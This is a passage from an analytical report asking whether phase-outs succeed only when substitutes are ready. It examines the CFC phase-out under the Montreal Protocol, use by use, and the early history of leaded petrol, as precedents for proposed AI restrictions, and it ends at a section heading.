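# Does a phase-out succeed only when a substitute is ready? CFCs, leaded petrol and tasks handed to AI

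## What does it mean to say that a substitute decided a phase-out?

A phase-out deliberately ends the production or use of a technology or substance, usually on a schedule. Two of the best-known examples are the worldwide phase-outs of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and of leaded petrol. Both products were in everyday use before governments acted against them, and both have now almost disappeared. Writers who want to restrict other entrenched technologies, from fossil fuels to artificial intelligence, therefore cite these phase-outs as proof that societies can abandon what they have widely adopted. A common reply is that these two cases were easy because industry had a substitute to sell.

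In September 2024, Tom Dlal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum for the anniversary of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, calling it one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter answered that the problem had been "exceptionally easy" because a few firms made the chemicals in very few plants and switching to other chemicals was simple. The commenter concluded that the treaty was a poor guide to harder problems such as climate change and AI. Another reply was that governments still had to reach a joint decision, and that a handful of laboratories dominate AI too. Nobody in the thread asked what an easy switch consists of, or when this one became easy.

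### The precedents in a proposal for AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving a single international body a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI. Member states would forbid everyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, and the paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. As a precedent, it cites CFCs. Scientists discovered the damage, governments agreed to end production, and the world moved to "the safer HFC technology" (hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in much of cooling). A footnote adds that government restrictions on leaded petrol helped the rise of unleaded petrol, which was "initially less competitive" but later overtook it.

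According to the petrol footnote, governments acted while the better product was still behind, and their action helped it catch up. If that is right, the replacement was at least partly a result of the phase-out, though a sceptic could cite the same text to argue that it was the cause. The CFC story also ends with a replacement, but the sentence on it does not make clear which came first.

The proposal also depends on a substitute, because the consortium would try to build safer kinds of AI to replace today's. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the safer designs they mention cannot compete with ordinary models that use more computing power. In effect, they are hoping that safer AI will become a workable replacement, as unleaded petrol did. They also set political feasibility aside, so they don't say whether governments would act before the safer designs had caught up.

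The proposed pause in AI development also differs from the precedents. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause*, which puts the Montreal Protocol first in its list of comparable treaties, points out that a pause would not affect products people already use. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise describes a regime that would let people keep running existing AI systems unless these were catastrophically dangerous. Under such a halt, people would forgo future benefits but lose nothing they now rely on, so the question of a substitute hardly arises. CFCs and leaded petrol are closer to the case where people have to manage without an AI system they already depend on.

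### What the two products did

Thomas Midgley of General Motors first synthesised CFCs in 1928 while looking for a non-flammable, non-toxic refrigerant (Environmental Investigation Agency, *Four before Forty*, 2025). Makers of aerosol sprays and foams also used them. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Sunlight then breaks them apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone, which screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974, and the consequence people feared most was skin cancer.

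Midgley also invented leaded petrol. Adding a small amount of a lead compound to petrol prevents knocking, in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment in the cylinder, and so allows more powerful and efficient engines. The exhaust carried the lead into air, dust and soil. Lead is poisonous to the nervous system, especially in young children.

### Terms, and a test of success

A ban, or legal prohibition, is only one way to carry out a phase-out. *From terminating to transforming* (Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2021) also lists taxes, subsidy removal and performance standards. A phase-down reduces use without aiming to end it. Countries agreed to a phase-down of HFCs in the 2016 Kigali Amendment, after researchers recognised that these replacements for CFCs were themselves powerful greenhouse gases (Stimson Center, *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*).

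Abandonment happens when users leave a technology without any rule requiring it. *Technology discontinuation as a continuous process* (Sardo and Pfotenhauer, 2025) gives the example of sailing ships, which were slowly replaced by more efficient steamships. Abandonment has to be kept separate from phase-out here because a case where everyone would have left anyway is no evidence of what governments can bring about.

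A substitute is whatever performs the old technology's function once that technology is gone. It can be another product or process, or a changed way of doing things, such as using a stick deodorant instead of a spray. It can also be people, which is the sense that matters when an AI system is withdrawn from a task. A drop-in substitute works in existing equipment with little or no modification. The installed base is all the equipment, habits and organisations that have grown up around the old technology. A new refrigerant that needs a different compressor is useful to a firm designing next year's refrigerators but not to a family with a ten-year-old one.

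This report counts a phase-out as a success if use falls close to zero and people either still have the function by other means or have knowingly given it up. "Close to" leaves room for small exemptions. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, notes in Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) that the ozone treaty let small amounts of the chemicals continue for essential uses that had no alternative. "Knowingly" excludes a function lost by accident, for example because nobody noticed that the last person able to perform it had retired.

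This test is narrow, and Rinscheid and colleagues would want a wider one. They complain that phase-out policies tend to replace one component and leave the surrounding system alone. Their example is Britain, which stopped using coal to generate power while much of its energy system continued to support natural gas. The end of coal power still counts as a success here, because the test is only whether the old technology went. Harm done by the replacement matters, but it is a separate question.

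### Necessary, sufficient, or the main cause

"It only worked because there was a substitute" can express at least three claims, and different evidence would refute each.

The necessity claim is that no phase-out succeeds without a substitute. A single technology would refute it if its use fell close to zero, nothing took over its function and people accepted the loss. But if a substitute is whatever performs the function, and success means that the function continues, then every success has a substitute by definition. No history could refute the claim, and it wouldn't help a government decide whether to act. Success therefore has to include cases where people give up the function on purpose. For the same reason, the interesting version of the claim is that no phase-out succeeds unless a substitute is available when governments decide on it. If governments adopted a ban with no substitute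 ready, and firms met it with a new product by the deadline, that would refute this version but not the original one.

The sufficiency claim is that once a substitute exists, the phase-out will succeed. A case where the old technology stayed in use despite a good, affordable substitute would be evidence against it. CFCs are a partial example. According to Parson, efforts to cut ozone-depleting chemicals had stalled for ten years by the mid-1980s. Aerosol sprays were the exception, but growth in other uses quickly made up for that cut, so having a substitute for one use did not eliminate CFCs. Few people defend the sufficiency claim outright, but some policy advice comes close to it. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) draws the lesson that targets and timetables will not work for greenhouse gases and that the best path is to develop reliable, profitable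 substitutes.

The main-cause claim is that several things mattered and the substitute mattered most. This is probably what careful sceptics have in mind, and it is much harder to refute, because one counterexample is not enough. For CFCs there is no shortage of rival causes. The 2019 Legal Planet post names a small industry made up of diversified firms, and the fact that the countries emitting the chemicals were also the likely victims. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) gives the most credit to the Multilateral Fund, through which wealthy countries passed money and technology to developing ones. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, stresses scale: he puts the CFC market at about $10 billion around the time of the treaty, against a stock-market value of $4 trillion for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. (The size of a market and the value of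 a company are different quantities, so the ratio is only suggestive.)

The claim that a substitute was the main cause of a phase-out would be weaker if phase-outs with equally good substitutes had very different outcomes, or if firms or governments changed sides when the substitutes had not improved. Even with such evidence, the causes would be hard to rank because they overlap. The 2019 post attributes industry's weak resistance partly to the substitutes themselves, and the Multilateral Fund paid for their adoption. The ranking may depend on whether we count that money under "substitute" or "treaty design".

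### Available to whom, and when

The same blog has published both sides of the argument about CFCs. According to a 2019 post, the producers had substitutes that were available or "in the pipeline". In 2026, Parson called the story that alternatives were known and available beforehand "almost entirely wrong". This is partly a real disagreement about history, but some of it may come from the word "available", which has four meanings that are easy to confuse.

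- *Known in a laboratory.* Someone has made the thing and has reason to think it could do the job. DuPont, then the largest CFC producer, identified a gas called HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of manufacturing it in 1980, according to Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. Neither event put a refrigerator that ran on it into a shop.
- *Sold for some uses.* Customers can buy it, but only for part of what the old product did. When the US Congress first took up CFCs in the 1970s, it dealt with the "nonessential" uses, which Pielke explains were those with substitutes readily to hand, and put off the rest. In the same year, then, a substitute could be available for one use of CFCs and missing for another.
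- *Affordable at full scale.* Factories can supply the whole market at a price that buyers can bear, including buyers in poor countries.
- *Working in the installed base.* People can use it in the equipment and organisations they already have, or can convert or replace these before the deadline.

These kinds of readiness do not always arrive in that order. A drop-in substitute can work in old machines long before anyone makes enough of it. Both sceptics and enthusiasts treat evidence of one kind of readiness as evidence of the others. A patent from 1980 shows that chemists had the technical knowledge, but judging whether the switch was easy also requires information about prices, quantities and the machines already in people's homes.

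Governments decide on a ban years before it takes full effect, so it matters when a substitute became available. The decision to phase out CFCs has no single date. In 1987 negotiators agreed on caps and future cuts, which governments then tightened repeatedly until they amounted to a complete phase-out. A substitute that works by the final deadline explains how people complied, but it can explain why governments voted as they did only if it existed when they voted, or if they at least expected it. If it appeared between the vote and the deadline, the ban may have led to its development. Jehn (2026) writes that the major producers backed the phase-out only after substitutes had been found. How to interpret this claim depends largely on whether "found" means a promising compound or a finished product.

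Pielke's two published versions of his account differ on this point. In the Dialogue Earth version, he attributes DuPont's business opportunity solely to substitutes for CFCs. In the later revision, he attributes it solely to the *need* for substitutes, which came from the prospect of regulation. There he also quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who thought that regulation and substitutes had depended on each other and that many people believed "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation". A promise is less than any of the four kinds of availability, but it may have been enough to get a treaty signed.

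## Were replacements for CFCs ready when the Montreal Protocol was signed?

The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 agreed to cut production and imports of the main CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's timeline, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The treaty only later required a full phase-out, so industry could have been ready to meet the 1987 target without being ready to give up CFCs entirely.

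CFCs had uses as different as propelling deodorant from a can and cleaning circuit boards. A replacement for one use often did not work for another, so whether a replacement was ready has to be judged separately for each use.

### Aerosols

In the mid-1970s more than half the CFCs consumed in the United States went into spray cans, according to the Federal Register (1993), the US government's official journal of rules. This use was the easiest to replace because the propellant only has to push the product out of the can, which hydrocarbon gases or a hand pump can also do. The alternatives were also cheaper. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, a history by people who worked on the phase-out, report that the price difference was large enough for Mexico's aerosol industry to lead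 its own switch.

Companies began removing CFCs from spray cans soon after Molina and Rowland's warning of 1974. SC Johnson says it dropped them from its aerosols worldwide in 1975. Gillette and others followed, some consumers boycotted the old sprays, and almost every American company had switched before the federal ban. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) lists the stages of that ban. Chemical firms had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols on 15 October 1978, and manufacturers had to stop filling cans with them two months later. Interstate shipment of old stock ended in April 1979. A few sprays, such as inhaled medicines, were exempt. The ban cut the use of CFCs in American aerosols by about 95%.

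*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, quotes a company spokesman who complained that the timetable "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products". DuPont had wanted to sell a less harmful chemical of its own but had run out of time to bring it to market. In 1978, shoppers could already buy roll-on deodorant instead of aerosols, but DuPont had no replacement chemical ready to sell.

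European governments rejected the American approach, and most European firms went on filling cans with CFCs. These firms denied that alternatives were available even though, as Andersen and colleagues point out, the aerosols they exported to the United States contained no CFCs. In 1987 cosmetic and convenience sprays still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage each does to ozone. A cheap substitute had been on sale for about a decade without displacing CFCs where neither governments nor customers insisted on it, which is good evidence against the claim that a ready substitute is enough for a phase-out.

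The treaty quickly changed that. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* describes how European aerosol makers first hoped for a drop-in chemical from their usual suppliers. Then a few brands began advertising "ozone friendly" sprays, and the rest of the industry followed them to hydrocarbons within about two years of the treaty. Converting the filling plants cost more at first, but hydrocarbons were cheaper than the chemical industry's alternative. By the end of the 1980s, most countries in the European Community were on course for a 90% cut by the end of 1990.

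### Refrigerants, and what DuPont had found

A refrigerant must meet stricter requirements than a propellant. It has to boil and condense at the right temperatures inside a machine that people expect to run for years, and it should not burn or poison anyone if it leaks. Refrigerants used before CFCs included ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, which were toxic, flammable or both, so few people in 1974 considered them acceptable replacements.

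Chemists knew where to look for substitutes. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, explains that a good candidate had to resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon. HCFCs still contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the ozone layer. Replacing both chlorine atoms gives HFC-32, which has no chlorine. Patents on such compounds go back to the 1930s. Factories already made HCFC-22 on a large scale, but most of the other candidates existed only on paper or in laboratories.

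DuPont went further than most. It spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner, and its scientists had identified several by the end of the decade. Maxwell and Briscoe report that all of these were too toxic or too costly. In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its limits on CFCs beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped organise a trade association to oppose the plan. Pressure for regulation then faded, as new scientific reports lowered the predicted loss of ozone to between 2 and 4% and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. DuPont stopped funding the research programme. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

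Heckert had an interest in blaming the market for his company's decision. But Dugoua, drawing on Parson's history of the treaty, says that manufacturers in general ended this research around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. DuPont had therefore patented its HFC-134a process in 1980 shortly before it stopped funding that line of work.

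DuPont changed its position on CFC limits in 1986. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole the year before, and CFC use was still growing. In June, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, two scientists in DuPont's CFC division, ran the growth figures through atmospheric models and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The company concluded that world production should not rise further, and in September it publicly supported international limits. Steed also thought that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted, and DuPont preferred a treaty that would bind its foreign competitors too.

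Producers could also make money from substitutes. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become bulk chemicals with thin margins. The substitutes would be harder to manufacture, so fewer firms could compete, and DuPont expected to sell them at five to ten times the price. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the only thing then missing was a worldwide market for costlier materials, which governments would have to create. They list DuPont's progress on substitutes among its reasons for supporting limits, but call that progress "limited".

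CFCs sold for between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram in the late 1980s, according to Andersen and colleagues, so even a tenfold increase would have raised the price to no more than $17.50. The refrigerant was a minor part of the cost of a new refrigerator or air conditioner. An international team of experts convened by the EPA in 1987 estimated a lower price, three to five times that of CFCs, and thought that capturing and reusing the refrigerant already in circulation would be cheaper still.

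Manufacturers worried more about the machines people already owned. They wanted the new chemicals to arrive with new models, so that nobody had to scrap working equipment. When DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs altogether, its long-standing allies among CFC users were alarmed, because they had billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on nothing else. Buyers could afford the substitute, but it did not work in the equipment they already had.

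When the protocol was signed, nobody could buy HFC-134a, the leading replacement for CFC-12, in quantity. In 1988 the trade press did not expect commercial production before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990, with the British producer ICI a few months behind. Car makers helped to bring the date forward by jointly announcing that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as they could get it, although regulators had not yet approved it. In the meantime, garages bought about $2 billion worth of equipment for recovering and recycling CFC-12 from car air conditioners. This equipment reduced the amount of CFCs that had to be made, though it did not replace them.

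Even so, refrigeration was slow to change. Falkner reports that the sector's consumption of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990 and began to fall only after that. By the mid-1990s American manufacturers were selling refrigerators cooled with HFC-134a and insulated with foam made from HCFCs. Large commercial systems relied on both HFCs and HCFCs.

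In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. The big German firms campaigned against the design, then adopted it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household refrigerator market. Manufacturers had already known of the technology and turned it down. American safety rules kept it out of the United States. Refrigerator makers therefore had an alternative in 1987, but they considered it unacceptable, and many of them later changed their minds.

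### Foams

Foam makers used CFCs to blow bubbles into plastic, and the CFCs were harder to replace in foam that had to keep the gas inside. In the open-cell foam used in cushions, the gas escapes during manufacture. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, judge that methods that existed in 1975, or that firms introduced soon afterwards, could have replaced CFCs almost entirely in this kind of foam. Closed-cell foam, the rigid kind in refrigerator walls and buildings, relies on the trapped gas for insulation, and they assume that its manufacturers could only have halved their use of CFCs.

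Food packaging was the easiest use of CFCs to replace, since a restaurant can wrap a hamburger in something else. Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, a study for the research organisation RAND, warned that if a limit on CFCs raised prices, customers might buy other materials and some foam-packaging firms would close, with up to 2,000 layoffs. Some foam packaging already contained no CFCs. When protesters targeted fast-food chains after the discovery of the ozone hole, the EPA brought the packaging firms and environmental groups together, and in 1988 the firms promised to stop using CFCs within a year. They switched to hydrocarbons and to HCFC-22, which the Food and Drug Administration had approved for this use that year.

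Replacing CFCs in insulation took longer. In December 1989 German manufacturers announced a way to halve the CFC in insulating foam without losing energy performance. In the mid-1990s producers replaced much of the remaining CFC with HCFCs, which were a stopgap because the treaty had by then begun to control them too.

### Electronics cleaning

Soldering leaves circuit boards with a residue of flux, which helps solder stick. Manufacturers washed it off with CFC-113. In the early 1970s they used very little, according to Willi and colleagues, but by 1988 world consumption had reached 276,700 tonnes. Most of the dependence that electronics firms defended in 1987 had therefore developed after the first warning about ozone.

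The electronics industry maintained that modern manufacturing could not do without CFCs, and chemical firms agreed that the solvent CFC-113 would be much harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required suppliers to clean with CFC solvents. In September 1987, it would have been sensible to guess that electronics cleaning would be the last use of CFCs to end.

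In January 1988, four months after the signing, the telephone company AT&T announced that a water-based cleaner made with plant-based terpenes worked as well as CFC-113. It had spent about a year on the research in anticipation of the treaty. Other firms changed their soldering so that circuit boards needed no washing. Andersen and colleagues trace part of the inspiration for this no-clean process to engineers at a Ford plant in São Paulo, who had made a less corrosive flux from local plants. The US military dropped its requirement. By 1992 world consumption of CFC-113 had fallen to 126,500 tonnes, less than half the 1988 level, and virtually all the major electronics companies had committed to stop using it by 1995.

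DuPont had expected to sell these customers a replacement chemical, but the electronics industry did not wait for one. An environmental manager at one large firm told Maxwell and Briscoe, "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace." DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business when the industry switched.

Falkner offers several explanations for the speed. Cleaning was a small part of the product's cost, the industry had no close ties to chemical suppliers, and its engineers were used to changing their processes. Refrigerator makers, by contrast, had worked closely with the chemical companies for decades and looked to them for a substitute. In 1987 people in both industries said that CFCs were essential, but those claims were a poor predictor of how long each industry would take to replace them.

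### Was the breakthrough already made?

The histories cited so far come largely from participants or from interviews with them, and participants like to claim credit. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) uses data to test whether substitutes were ready in 1987. If they were, research on them should have been mostly finished by then, and the treaty should have made little difference to it. The study was published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, but the estimates given here are from the working paper, dated three days before the journal accepted the article.

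She selected 14 molecules that experts had regarded as the best candidates, 12 from an industry programme's report of December 1988 and two from later histories. She searched 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every English name of each molecule. The number of patents and articles mentioning them was low and flat until 1987, then climbed steeply. For the average molecule, patents per year rose by 551% and articles by 594%.

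A rise like that could simply mean that chemists were publishing and patenting more in general. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with similar chemicals that the treaty did not affect. She started with hazardous air pollutants, a group of 171 industrial substances, such as benzene and formaldehyde, that American law lists as harmful to health or the environment. She left out those with far higher counts than the substitutes and kept the 28 whose trends before 1987 were closest to theirs.

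Her main method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the substitutes after 1987 and subtracts the change in the comparison group:

effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (pollutants after − pollutants before)

This isolates the effect of the treaty if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. She also adjusted for the documents' subject matter, using an algorithm that sorts texts into topics by their words. She found about 21 extra patents a year for each molecule between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400% on the pre-treaty average of 5.4. For articles, she found about 13 extra a year up to 1995, against an earlier average of 2.2. That is an increase of 576%, though she gives 500% in her introduction. The effect became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles.

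Many patents mention several of the molecules, so the method counts them more than once, turning 3,270 patents into 5,999 observations. Dugoua therefore repeated the analysis with all 14 molecules treated as one, and compared them with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of pollutants chosen to match the substitutes' record up to 1985. The increases shrank to about 135% for patents and 177% for articles (rounded to 180% in her introduction). The first method gives roughly 294 extra patents a year and the second gives 84. The lower estimate is safer to quote, and it still means that patenting more than doubled.

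Dugoua also tested whether firms had made their breakthrough earlier and kept it secret, as European producers suspected of DuPont in 1986. If a firm had hidden a technology, she reasons, it would have rushed to patent it before a competitor did once the treaty created a market, causing a spike in patents in the months after September 1987. Monthly counts rose only gradually. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied, the two most active firms, did file patents that others later cited heavily, and Dugoua concedes that they probably had a head start on some technologies. But most of their innovation came later. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers account for 43% of the patents.

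Dugoua's list of molecules dates mostly from the year after the treaty, so it may favour chemicals that had just begun to attract attention, which would exaggerate the increase in patents. Her estimates also include the effects of everything else that happened to CFCs after 1987, including the later amendments and stronger evidence about the ozone hole. To check whether public alarm could explain the rise, she looked at six substitutes that had no consumer uses, and patents on almost all of these rose sharply too. More fundamentally, patents measure effort, and firms go on patenting improvements to products they already sell, so her data alone cannot prove that the substitutes of 1987 were unusable. The data do fit well with the other evidence about HFC-134a. Firms filed about one patent a year on it before the treaty and about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990, when they were racing to build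 the first plants.

### The case that replacements were ready

Dugoua names the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Geoffrey Heal among those who hold that substitutes already existed or that industry backed the cuts because it had achieved a breakthrough. She quotes Sunstein as saying that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives". DuPont had decided in 1986 to revive its research, and the industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years. Maxwell and Briscoe also conclude that the switch was feasible because producers had identified alternatives by the early 1980s. Sunstein's word "initiated" is therefore fair, but the transition was not complete.

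The sceptics' stronger argument is that some cuts needed no new chemical. In another RAND study, *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions*, Mooz, Dole and colleagues (1982) reviewed about 100 ways of reducing emissions from uses other than aerosols, from different working practices to different products. They judged that nine could go ahead without serious economic effects nationwide. Dugoua agrees that large early cuts were cheap, and thinks this is why production fell so fast after 1987. In her account, the cost of further cuts rose steeply as firms got closer to zero.

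Willi and colleagues make the boldest version of the case by asking what would have happened if governments had acted from 1975 with technology that was feasible at the time. McFarland, the DuPont scientist who helped change the company's position in 1986, co-wrote the paper. In their scenario, CFC use in aerosols falls by 97% in 1975, better servicing cuts the remaining production by a quarter, and HCFC-22 replaces 20% of CFC-12's refrigerant use from 1980. Peak levels of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes would have been about 20% lower, and would have returned to their 1980 level some 20 years sooner. The Antarctic ozone hole would still have formed, but it would have been smaller.

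They are right about aerosols, since North America did almost exactly this. Elsewhere the scenario relies on evidence from after the treaty was signed. It ends all use of CFC-113 in 1975, based on announcements by AT&T in 1988 and Digital Equipment Corporation in 1990. The halving of CFCs in insulating foam rests on a German announcement of December 1989, and the car recycling equipment dates from the same year. The authors reply that firms made these changes quickly once the treaty gave them a motive, and could have made them earlier with an earlier motive. That may well be true, but it suggests that industry could have developed substitutes sooner, which is different from having them ready. The authors also leave out HFC-134a because nobody sold it before the treaty, and they assume that CFCs continued to meet every need the alternatives could not. Even on their optimistic assumptions,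 the technology of the 1970s would have allowed deep cuts but not a phase-out.

### Which kind of "available"?

The previous section separated four things that people mean when they call a substitute available. In September 1987 the answers differed by use.

| Use | Known in a laboratory | Sold for some uses | Affordable at full scale | Working in the installed base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | Yes | Yes | Yes | After converting the filling plants |
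| Refrigeration and air conditioning | Yes | HCFC-22 only | No | No |
| Packaging and cushion foam | Yes | Yes | Largely | Largely |
| Insulating foam | Yes | In part | No | No |
| Electronics cleaning | Under development | Hardly | No | No |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. HCFC-22 is the hardest to classify, because Dugoua thinks its toxicity ruled out most uses besides foam, while Falkner reports that refrigerator makers adopted it. It is clearer that chemists knew of a workable substitute for every use except perhaps electronics, but that only aerosols and the simpler foams had one that could supply the whole market at an affordable price. For machines already in people's homes, the only alternative to new CFCs was recycled CFCs.

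The claim that the Montreal Protocol was easy because substitutes were ready is about half right. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs by 50%, and much of that cut could come from replacing CFCs in the remaining aerosols and conserving or reusing them elsewhere. Ending CFC use entirely depended on substitutes that chemists were still developing, and governments and firms reasonably expected them to succeed.

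In London in June 1990, the parties to the treaty agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. Industry was better prepared than it had been in 1987. European aerosol makers had nearly finished converting, and electronics firms knew how to do without CFC-113. But DuPont had announced that the first commercial plant for HFC-134a, the main replacement in refrigerators and cars, would open at the end of 1990, about six months after the London agreement. The United States later moved its own phase-out date to the end of 1995, and the parties added HCFCs to the list of controlled substances at Copenhagen in 1992.

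The chemical industry's substitutes also replaced a smaller share of these substances than the attention they receive would suggest. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the uses that once relied on ozone-depleting substances had gone over to HFCs or their fluorinated successors. The other 85% had gone to different kinds of product or process, to tighter containment, or to doing without, so someone who had looked in 1987 only for a chemical to use in the same machines would have missed most of what eventually replaced CFCs. Some of these changes saved money only in the long run. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) assumed that such alternatives would need $2,000 of new equipment for every tonne of CFCs replaced and would then save $200 a year, so recovering the cost would take ten years. Yet many American industries left CFCs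 faster or at lower cost than expected, according to the World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States*.

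## Did better fuels end leaded petrol?

When governments first agreed to cut CFCs, chemists were still developing many of the replacements. By contrast, when leaded petrol reached the market in 1923, motorists could already buy other fuels that did the same job, yet leaded petrol dominated for about fifty years. Its decline in the United States began with a law about other pollutants.

### Knock, octane and what lead did

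A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, then lights it with a spark. The higher the compression ratio, the more work the engine gets from the same fuel. But compression also heats the mixture, and too much heat causes knock, which wastes power and can damage the engine. Octane measures how well a fuel resists knock. Cars run badly on fuel with a lower octane than their engines were designed for, so the octane of the fuel on sale limits which engines manufacturers can build.

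One way to raise petrol's octane is to mix in an additive. In about 1919 Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors (GM), divided the possible additives into those needed in high percentages and those needed in low ones. Benzol, a coal product that is mainly benzene, worked well at 40% of the mixture. Ethanol, or ordinary alcohol, worked at 10 to 20%. Tetraethyl lead, which Midgley's team at GM tested successfully in December 1921, needed only a few grams per gallon. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2003), a conference paper on the fuel's early history, three grams do about as much as a pint and a half of ethanol. Treating a gallon with tetraethyl lead cost about a penny.

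The other way is to change the petrol at the refinery. Cracking breaks large oil molecules into smaller ones. Reforming turns chain-shaped molecules into rings, such as benzene and its relatives, and isomerisation turns straight chains into branched ones. Rings and branched chains resist knock better than straight chains. These processes need expensive equipment, but a refinery that has it can make high-octane petrol with no additive. Much later, refiners also used MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether), another lead-free additive.

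### What General Motors knew in 1925

In October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five of them died. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol, and the US Public Health Service called a conference for May 1925. By then GM, Standard Oil and DuPont were partners in the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. They defended it mainly by arguing that there was no alternative. Midgley told a meeting of chemists that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available".

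In *ETHYL*, a journal article on the same history, Kovarik (2005) compares such claims with what these men wrote elsewhere. In a 1922 paper, Midgley noted that the effect of alcohol and benzene on knock had been known for some time. The year before, he had driven a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30% alcohol. Four months after the conference, Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote privately to Kettering that three kinds of substitute were on the market: petrol from a newer cracking process, benzol blends, and petrol made from certain crude oils. Standard's own benzol blend was so popular around Baltimore that the company could not withdraw it.

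Kettering was more careful than Midgley. He told the conference that alcohols and benzene-type compounds could prevent knock, but that the industry could not achieve this across the large volume of ordinary petrol. In a speech a few years earlier, he had said that American distillers made enough industrial alcohol to meet less than 4% of the country's fuel demand, and that replacing petrol with alcohol would take more than half of all farmland. Kovarik answers that preventing knock did not require replacing petrol. He calculates that a 20% alcohol blend would have used about 9% of the grain and sugar crops, at a time when farmers had a surplus and Prohibition had left distilleries idle.

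It is harder to say whether alcohol could have competed on price. In 1932 filling stations in Ames, Iowa, sold a 10% alcohol blend for 17 cents a gallon, the same as leaded petrol. But in the 1930s legislators in eight states considered nearly three dozen bills to subsidise alcohol fuel, which suggests that it struggled without help. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003), an economic study of the American phase-out, says that refiners used lead because it was cheaper than alcohol-based additives. Kovarik is also arguing a case, and the industries that developed leaded petrol have called his reading of the documents distorted. The documents show that people knew of the alternatives and could buy them, but not whether anyone could have supplied them to the whole country as cheaply as lead.

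### Why lead lasted for half a century

Low cost was only part of the reason. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead, including every major brand except Sunoco. Ethyl licensed about 10,000 of the country's 12,000 wholesalers to handle its product, and refused those who cut prices or put alcohol or benzene in their other fuels. By the time the Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1940, leaded petrol was the standard fuel.

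The government did little to help the alternatives compete on safety. After the 1925 conference, a committee of medical experts had a few months to study garage workers and drivers, and in January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and asked for the research to continue. But independent research stalled for about forty years, and most of the work came from a laboratory run by Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol as dangerous, so a company with a safer fuel could not advertise it as safer.

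GM's researchers had expected lead to be temporary. They thought oil would run out within a few decades and alcohol would replace it. In the meantime, lead would let manufacturers build high-compression engines, which would later run well on alcohol. Then drillers opened new oil fields in the late 1920s, and the plan lapsed. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted in 1925 that by the time the public and the government noticed the harm, leaded petrol would be nearly universal and many cars would not be able to run on anything else.

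As with European aerosols, having substitutes on sale was not enough to displace leaded petrol. Petrol is the weaker of the two examples, though, because the alternatives to lead probably cost more.

### The converter created the demand

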